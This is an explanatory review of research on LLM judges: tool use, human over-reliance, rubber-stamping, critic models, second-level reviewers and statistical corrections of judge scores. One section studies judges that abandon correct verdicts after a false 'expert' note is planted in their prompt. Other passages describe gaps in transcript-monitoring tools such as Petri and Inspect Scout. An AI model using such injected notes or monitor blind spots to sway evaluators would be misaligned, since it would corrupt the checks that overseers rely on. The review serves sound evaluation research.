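The third procedure can improve verdicts, but it gives a reader only more of the judge's own reasoning to examine, with no evidence from outside it. In *VERDICT*, a software library for combining judges, Kalra and Tang (2025) had GPT-4o explain its verdict and then verify it in a second call. With three such pairs of calls, accuracy on a test of factual claims rose from 64.7% to 79.2%.

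Tools do give a judge new evidence. You and colleagues analysed 34 tool-using judges, of which 17 could run code and 13 could search the web. However, their comparison of small judges on existing benchmarks shows no consistent advantage for systems that perform checks. On a test of subtle errors, TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 83.7%, while the best judge without such checks scored 73.9%. On another test the corresponding scores were 66.7% and 67.7%, and most of the other systems with checks did worse than the judges without them. The systems are built on different models, and the tests use fixed pairs of answers, so the results are a poor guide to tasks where the decisive evidence is in a file or on a website.

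*ProofPatch* (2026) illustrates that outside evidence can correct a judge's mistakes but may apply to few cases. It examines whether mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean mean the same as the originals in ordinary language. Lean's checks found 47 statements to be false or contradictory, and the LLM judge had already flagged 40 of them as unfaithful. For five of the other seven, the gold label was also "unfaithful". But even a broader set of such checks caught only 8% of the unfaithful statements, while the judge caught 87%. Replacing the judge's verdict with Lean's result where they conflicted therefore raised accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%. Adding Lean's results to the judge's prompt gave 84.0%.

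### A false note in the prompt

A judge can also find decisive evidence and then rule against it. *Grounded but Not Immune*, the study of judges misled by a planted verdict, tested four judges on about 980 tasks that other agents had attempted. The tasks involved files, databases, software and web research, and the judges had tools for inspecting the results. Each judge assessed the work once normally and once with a note in its prompt saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

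| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Notes only where the judge was right | Notes on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict is correct, so following it helps. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when every note was false.

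In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. With the note in its prompt, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. This pattern accounted for 67% of the correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 abandoned and 75% of those that Opus 4.7 abandoned. Both models were also more likely to abandon a correct verdict in longer investigations, though this may be because harder tasks take longer.

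The row count makes that mistake easy to notice, but other cases are harder. In one task, the agent was asked for five instruments in New York's Metropolitan Museum and called one of them a "huqin". The museum calls it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted the name in two of three runs without the note, but rejected it in every run with the note, citing the same facts. The right verdict depends on how exact the name had to be.

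The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6, including these two:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and to decide for itself | 5% | 12% |
| Require specific evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |

Requiring evidence barely reduced the harm, presumably because the judges usually had the evidence already. The warning reduced it much more but also removed more than half of the useful corrections. If *q* is the share of contradicting notes that are right, the warning prevents errors in 0.13(1 − *q*) of the verdicts and loses corrections in 0.18*q*, so it improves accuracy only if *q* is below about 0.42. Roughly a quarter of the notes in the experiment were right, but a careful human reviewer's objections would probably be right more often.

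Not all the corrections show good judgment. Across the four judges, only about a third came from a new check that the note prompted. In another 29%, the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be right.

### Links from scores to transcripts

Several tools help reviewers find the evidence behind a verdict on a long conversation. In one of them, Petri, one model plays the user in simulated scenarios and another judges how the tested model behaved. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

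According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a reviewer sees the transcript next to scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as "concerning". The judge's justifications cite messages by number, for example [M3]. The reviewer also gets a summary and a list of notable moments, and can have another model score the same transcript. But the judge justifies only scores above 1, and on most scales 1 is the best score. A reviewer can therefore easily check the bad behaviour the judge reported but gets little help finding what it missed.

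The other tools work in a similar way. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets users require citations in the judge's explanation, and its web interface turns them into links. According to Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges*, each result also records which version of the criteria the judge used. The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs. A user asks a question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant refused a request, and gets an answer and an explanation, with links to the messages cited. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* notes that Scout removes system messages by default. A judge asked whether a model obeyed its system prompt would therefore not see that prompt unless the user changed this setting.

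A link to a message is less precise than a quotation, especially if the message is long. An earlier version of Petri, described in Safety Research's *Transcript System*, stored the exact words the judge cited and, if the program found them, their position in the message.

### A record for one requirement

The hotel instruction from InFoBench asked for ten one-sentence reviews. Suppose that one of the reviews in a response has two sentences. A record of the verdict on this requirement could look like this, with invented details:

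| Field | Entry | Mainly makes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Material judged | full instruction and response, attached | verifiable |
| Criterion | Each review is one sentence long. One longer review means "no". | both |
| Quoted passage | "The room was cold. Nobody answered the phone." (customer 4) | verifiable |
| Check of the quotation | exact search by a program: found once, in review 4 | both |
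| Check of the criterion | the judge counted two sentences in the passage | reviewable |
| Verdict | no | |
| Judge version | Judge A, release of 3 November 2026, prompt version 5, temperature 0 | reviewable |
| Other input to the judge | none; no earlier reviews or scores | reviewable |
| Full output and tool log | attached | reviewable |

A reader can use the first three fields to confirm that the "no" is right by finding the passage and counting its sentences. The program searches for the passage, so the reader doesn't have to.

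The judge version and the remaining fields matter when someone contests the verdict or wants to know whether other verdicts have the same fault. If the judge had miscounted, these fields would show which release and prompt to test again. The field for other input would show whether the judge had received a note like the ones in *Grounded but Not Immune*.

A "yes" on the same requirement would need more evidence, because no single quotation can show that all ten reviews are short enough. The record would have to list all ten reviews with a sentence count for each, and a program or reader would have to confirm that the list is complete.

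## Do human reviewers catch a judge's mistakes?

A complete record helps only if its reader checks the verdict. The main risk is over-reliance, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong verdict on a case they would have judged correctly alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured over-reliance on a related task, fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Bard gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority set the gold label.

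The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to verify facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They defined the rater's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.

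The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, rate the sentences without help, and an individual was right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six people who rated each sentence improved on this, but not enough to match the AI. (The paper puts the majority's accuracy at 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.)

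### Routing by confidence

People did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority for these sentences and the AI's verdict for all the others. If *s* is the share of sentences that go to people, *a* the AI's accuracy on the rest, and *h* the people's accuracy on their share, then

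combined accuracy = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sh*.

Here people rate 14.6% of the sentences (*s*), or about one in seven, and are right on 71.3% of them (*h*). The AI's accuracy on the rest works out at 92.4% (*a*). The combined accuracy is 89.3%, which is better than the AI alone.

The AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, which are never routed to a person. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain on new data would probably be a little smaller.

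### Ten ways to show the AI's work

Jain and colleagues then tested whether people would do better on the uncertain sentences with the AI's help, even though the AI was less accurate there than they were. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, worked under different conditions. One group had no help, and the others saw one of these displays:

- search results only
- search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence
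- the AI's overall judgment only
- the judgment and the AI's confidence
- evidence, reasoning and judgments
- evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, the fullest display
- two further combinations that left out the judgment
- a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not

Of the nine displays, only search results with quoted evidence led to a statistically significant improvement, with individual accuracy at 73.3%. Unaided accuracy was 69.3% according to a chart caption and 67.3% according to the statistical appendix, so the gain was four or six points. The lower baseline fits the paper's other figures better. One significant result among nine is fairly weak evidence on its own, but the breakdown by whether the AI was right suggests why this display might work better than the others.

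| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from this group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Showing people both the reasoning and the judgments made them much more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, presumably because people had to draw their own conclusions from them.

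Neither the confidence score nor warnings that the information could be misleading prevented over-reliance. The debate display caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right either. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and people may have ignored it. Some groups could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance.

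In a follow-up, more people rated the uncertain sentences with the evidence display, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them. Using these ratings for the routed sentences raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round of ratings.

### Practised reviewers gain less

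A later round with the same pool of people makes this more likely. Individuals, now practised, scored 82.7% on the whole set without help, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences they scored 74.1% without help, only one point below the 75.1% that individuals scored with evidence in the follow-up.

The evidence display no longer gave a significant improvement, and the fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3% when people had no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display. A team that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have experience.

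### From facts to instructions

The advice to show evidence without a verdict probably carries over to many requirements. For example, a reviewer could count the sentences in the passage quoted in the hotel reviews record before seeing the judge's "no".

Sending a judge's low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers is less certain to work, because the judge has to be less confident when it is wrong. On MCJudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 17% of its verdicts wrong but changed its verdict on only 5% of requirements across five runs, so a confidence score based on repeated runs would miss most of its errors.

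With subjective requirements, such as a calm tone, reviewers also help to set the standard as well as check whether the judge applied it.

People also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen.

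If the same holds for instructions, reviewers will catch a judge's miscounts more often than its misreadings of what the user asked for. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference, so motivation doesn't seem to have been the main problem. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. When reviewers were asked to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect.

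Some instructions tell a model how to do its work, and the response may not show whether the model followed them. In a small study, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to identify from the text alone the responses for which the model had followed such an instruction. There were 15, and the volunteers' majority vote identified none of them. To check a judge's verdict on this kind of instruction, reviewers need a log of the model's actions.

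*RITE* (2026) includes a more direct test of how people respond to an LLM judge. The judge, GLM-5, decided whether agents' answers solved users' e-commerce tasks. Six university participants assessed 100 runs, with three people on each. They gave their own assessments, which the software locked before showing them the judge's verdict and rationale. They then said whether they agreed with the judge.

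The majority's own answer matched the judge's verdict on 76 of the 100 runs. After seeing the verdict and rationale, participants agreed with the judge in 84% of individual responses. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is for majorities and the second is for individual responses, but they suggest that some people changed their answers to agree with the judge.

That would not necessarily be over-reliance. The judge was stricter than the participants, and in 22 of the 24 disagreements they accepted an answer that it rejected. Participants may have learned from its rationales about unsupported claims they had overlooked. *RITE* has no independent gold labels for these runs, so it can't distinguish participants who learned something from those who simply deferred to the judge.

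### The rubber-stamp effect

Reviewers who routinely approve a model's labels without examining them provide little real check on those labels. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and name trust, fatigue and repetition as causes. They discuss it for search engines, where people check a model's labels of which documents are relevant.

Rubber-stamping can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If people create gold labels by reviewing the judge's own verdicts, every error they approve counts as a correct verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found such an effect with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Model suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the models against these labels, F1 was as much as 0.56 higher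 for some categories than when they used labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

The simplest protection is to hide the automated verdict until the person has decided. The auditor in *MIRROR* (2026) labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores and examined the disagreements afterwards. Hiding the verdict isn't possible when people check the judge's critique itself, as Counsel's annotators did, so their approval rates may be somewhat too high.

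Dietz and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect in ordinary review work:

1. Insert some deliberately wrong labels among the model's real ones, either by flipping correct labels or by designing errors that are hard to spot.
2. Have people review the whole set without telling them which labels are false.
3. Count how many of the inserted errors they catch, and reward them for finding errors.

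They propose this test but don't run it. If reviewers see an LLM judge's rationale as well as its verdict, flipping the verdict would not be enough, because a "yes" above a rationale for "no" is easy to notice. The inserted error also needs its own plausible rationale.

The inserted errors should also resemble the judge's real ones. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. If reviewers catch 82% of these errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with wrong digits, 1.8% of all verdicts remain wrong. If they catch only 31%, as participants did with errors that required the rules to detect, 6.9% remain wrong. A test that used only miscounts could therefore make the review look much more effective than it is. The test should also record how many correct verdicts reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejects every verdict would catch every error.

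### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help human reviewers. The model, based on GPT-4, quotes parts of an answer and comments on possible faults. For much of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew which bugs a good critique should mention.

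CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. They wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's but were no more complete.

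The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

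CriticGPT probably did find faults that people had missed, but the two percentages don't measure how much it helped. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with. The reviewers had also read the critique, which may have misled some of them. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful as early evidence that showing reviewers where to look can help them.

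### Can a second model do the reviewing?

A second call to a language model costs much less than a human review. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested what they call a second-level judge, which receives the original task and the first judge's full output and is instructed to correct any errors. They tested it with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and three prompts for the first verdict. The tasks included detecting harmful content and checking answers against a reference.

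Nearly all the combinations got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost only about 0.01 in average F1. The small models Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most. Kalra and Tang's more favourable result with GPT-4o came from combining three verified verdicts, so verification may not have been the only cause of the gain.

In Biskupski and Kleber's test, the reviewer was always the same model as the judge, so it probably shared many of the judge's blind spots. A different model might do better, but it could instead reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models approve or reject restaurant recommendations. In one task, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The reviewing model sees the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation that is either correct or breaks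 exactly one of the user's criteria.

The researchers then varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps the recommending model supposedly took. They provided no trace, a short summary or a detailed walkthrough. The walkthrough also included a claim that the model had verified a particular criterion, which was false when the recommendation broke that criterion. The evidence stayed the same across versions and always included the excerpt that revealed the error.

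The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, so the traces did not make them overlook errors. But three of the five also rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew. The table shows the share of correct recommendations they rejected when the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described and when they did.

| Reviewing model | No names, no trace | No names, fullest trace | Names, no trace | Names, fullest trace |
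|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without names, Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. The trace had no clear effect for either model.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that has become worse at spotting errors from one that has become more suspicious. Chen and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory, which separates these possibilities. If *H* is the share of flawed recommendations a model rejects, *F* the share of correct ones it rejects, and *z* converts a share to a position on the normal curve, then

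*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means that a model is better at telling flawed work from correct work, and a lower *c* means that it rejects work more readily. Across all five models, when the excerpts had no names on them, *d*′ was 2.42 with no trace and 2.68 with the fullest trace, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The fullest trace made the models reject recommendations more readily, without making them worse at recognising errors.

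When the restaurants weren't named, the model's stated reason for about 60% of its wrongful rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Naming the restaurants eliminated this reason. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the model treated a criterion as broken because no excerpt confirmed it. A second model might treat a judge's long rationale the same way, although these models were reviewing recommendations, not verdicts. The results also don't show whether a trace could hide a hard-to-find error, because the decisive evidence was always visible.

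A detailed trace reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations, this extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

Excessive rejection also occurs in code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A team that chooses a reviewing model only by how many errors it catches could easily pick one that sends most correct work back to people.

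A reviewing model also needs to see what the user asked for. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a system that revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task. The system followed instructions less well than a copy that got no feedback, and every further round made it worse. Feedback was almost as harmful when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which might happen if a developer had put them in the system prompt. A second model that reads only the first judge's rationale and the user's message could therefore reject a correct verdict because it doesn't know the rule behind it.

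## How much human checking do automatic scores need?

A few hundred human labels can be enough to estimate how far a judge's scores are off on average. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical audit. The benchmark has 68 long data-analysis sessions with 2,225 questions, and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passes an answer if it is consistent with a reference answer. The researchers sampled 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, spread evenly over five tested models. Three annotators each marked 150 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale.

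They failed 22 of the answers that the judge had passed, and passed 9 of those it had failed. (The paper's table of results adds up to 229 and 221 answers instead of 225 each, which hardly changes the rates.) So 90.2% of the judge's passes were correct answers, and so were 4% of its fails. If the judge passes 80% of another model's answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

0.80 × 0.902 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.73.

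The 95% margin of error is about three percentage points with 225 labels in each group, and would be almost seven with 50. The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over to the new model, and this assumption can matter more than sample size.

Hiding the verdict from the annotators probably made the audit stricter. Xu and colleagues also had Codex, a coding agent, classify the causes of wrong answers. When annotators chose the cause themselves, they agreed with Codex on 81.5% of 200 cases. When they saw its label and evidence first, they accepted the label in 89% of another 200, even though the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases in that sample. The two samples differ, but the higher rate is consistent with people tending to approve labels they are shown.

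### Correction by sensitivity and specificity

The judge passed only about 41% of the audited models' answers. A better model gives fewer wrong answers that could be passed by mistake, so a smaller share of the judge's passes should be wrong. It may therefore be safer to describe the judge instead by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails.

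Of 1,000 answers from the audited models, the judge would pass about 410 and fail about 590. At the audit's rates, 370 of the passed answers and 24 of the failed ones would be correct. The judge would therefore pass 370 of 394 correct answers, a sensitivity of 94%, and fail 566 of 606 wrong ones, a specificity of 93%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct scores with a formula that two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests. If *p* is the share of answers that the judge passes, *q*<sub>1</sub> its sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> its specificity, the estimated share of correct answers is

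θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1).

For the model with 80% passes, this gives 84%, eleven points more than the first calculation, from the same 450 labels. The first calculation assumes that the share of the judge's passes that are wrong stays the same for the new model, while the second assumes that the share of wrong answers the judge passes stays the same. The second assumption seems more plausible for a model that is simply better, but a better model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Only labels for the new model's own answers can show which assumption holds.

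Uncorrected scores also make models look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. With this judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a difference of 40 percentage points shrinks to 24.

The uncertainty of the corrected score comes from both the judged answers and the labelled ones. With *n* judged answers, and human labels for *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong answers, its variance is approximately

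[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + θ²*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)².

Suppose the same judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 answers as correct and 100 as wrong. The corrected score is 50%, with a margin of error of ten points. The raw score's margin is three points, but it is centred on the wrong number. If people had instead labelled 200 random answers from the tested model, the margin would have been seven points, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise.

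A judge has to be fairly accurate before this correction beats using the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. At 90%, the correction helps only when the true share of correct answers is between 17% and 83%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges. None of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

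### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labelled answers come from the model under test, they are also direct evidence of how good that model is. Prediction-powered inference uses them in both ways. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the method combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In its basic form,

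estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labelled answers.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides data for an example. GPT-6 Astra judged whether an image supported written explanations of its persuasiveness. Three people judged the same 300 explanations, and the table shows their majority vote.

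| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejects | 33 | 20 |

The judge is stricter than the people by an average of (33 − 9)/300 = 0.08. Suppose the judge accepts 81% of 10,000 further explanations from the same source. The estimated share that people would accept is then 81% + 8% = 89%. The variance of this estimate is the variance of the differences divided by 300, plus the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

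A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average over the labelled answers).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, and in this example that λ is about 0.34. The next table shows each method applied to the same example.

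| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 81% | ±0.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 88% | ±7.1 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 89% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 90% | ±3.0 points |
| The 300 human labels alone | 90% | ±3.3 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error but is the least accurate. The correction by sensitivity and specificity is imprecise mainly because it divides by a small number (0.57), which magnifies every other error. Basic prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone, because this judge disagrees with people often enough to add more noise than information. PPI++ does best, but adding 10,000 of the judge's verdicts makes the 300 human labels only as informative as about 370.

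*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which methods of this kind have a smaller variance than correction by sensitivity and specificity. But prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the answers under test. Suppose a team labels answers from a model that is right half the time and uses the same judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. If the team applies this correction to a model that is right 90% of the time, which the judge scores at 84%, the estimate falls to 74%. Correction by sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 90%, provided the judge's rates are the same for both models.

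### What the labels cost

Lee, Kim and colleagues also compare costs. Three people paid $12 an hour, each spending one minute on an explanation, cost $0.60 per item. GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.017 per item and takes two seconds. People are therefore about 35 times as expensive, not counting recruitment and training.

At these prices, the 300 human labels in the example cost $180 and the judge's 10,000 verdicts cost $170. Spending that $170 on 283 more human labels instead would reduce the margin to 2.4 points, which is smaller than the margin for any estimate in the table except the uncorrected one. More human labels would therefore have been the better purchase for estimating a single average. The judge is worth its price if someone needs a verdict on every explanation, for example to filter them, because human labels for all 10,000 would cost $6,000.

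The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes one minute. Contractors in the CriticGPT study typically spent 50 minutes on one example. Three reviews of that length would cost $30 even at $12 an hour, and programmers usually earn more.

### Comparing two models

Labelling answers from every tested model is expensive, so a team might measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference, with Mistral Large as the judge.

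| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared sensitivity and specificity | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate rates for each model, twice the labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction widened its lead. This happened because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by *J*, so a small mismatch between the models becomes a large error. PPI++ put the better model ahead but greatly overstated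 its lead.

The two values of *J* clearly indicated a problem in biology but not in mathematics, because the judge's rates for the two models were statistically compatible there. The models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction estimated that Gemma 3 was 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels estimated a difference of −0.9 points (interval −8.4 to +5.9). A team that compares models should therefore label some answers from each of them. The LongDS-Bench audit has 90 labels per model, enough for a rough check but too few to separate models a few points apart.

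When the team replaces the judge, it can run the new judge on the answers that people have already labelled and measure the new judge's error rates without any new human work.

### Choosing which answers to label

All these methods require knowing how the labelled answers were chosen, and a random sample is the simplest choice. If people label only the verdicts the judge was least confident about, as in confidence routing, they may fix many errors, but the error rate they find will overstate the rate among the rest. One solution is to label all the uncertain verdicts and a random tenth of the others, then count each verdict in that tenth ten times in the estimate.

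If people check a random sample of 100 of the judge's passes and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all its passes are wrong. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, they would need to check about 300 and find no errors.

Checkers may look at the result after every batch and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, but ordinary intervals are only guaranteed to be valid if the sample size was fixed beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals stay valid whenever the checkers stop. The method also uses the judge's verdicts to choose which items people should audit.

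### Can a judge take an annotator's place?

A team may want to replace one of its annotators with an LLM judge instead of correcting an average. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision. The test needs only a modest number of examples labelled by several people. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

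The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a panel of human labels for each item, then replaces one label per panel with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the panels doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, the models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

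A judge passes if it agrees with people about as well as another person would. This is a low standard when people barely agree with each other.

### When people disagree

Disagreement between people can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose three people and a judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Two of the people will agree 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three 74% of the time, because the majority makes fewer errors than one person does. The judge seems to outperform people although it is only as accurate as each of them. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), comparisons with pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass people. A fair comparison leaves one person out and measures both that person and the judge against the others' labels.

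Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made such a matched comparison in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons between two responses, the best judge's kappa was 0.753 and the human kappa was 0.920, so judges still had a lot of room to improve. On 200 answers to technical questions, the best judge's kappa was 0.620 and the human kappa was 0.562. People agreed too little on these answers for their labels to be much use in finding a good judge's remaining errors, so the judge's higher kappa doesn't show that it assesses technical answers better than an expert.

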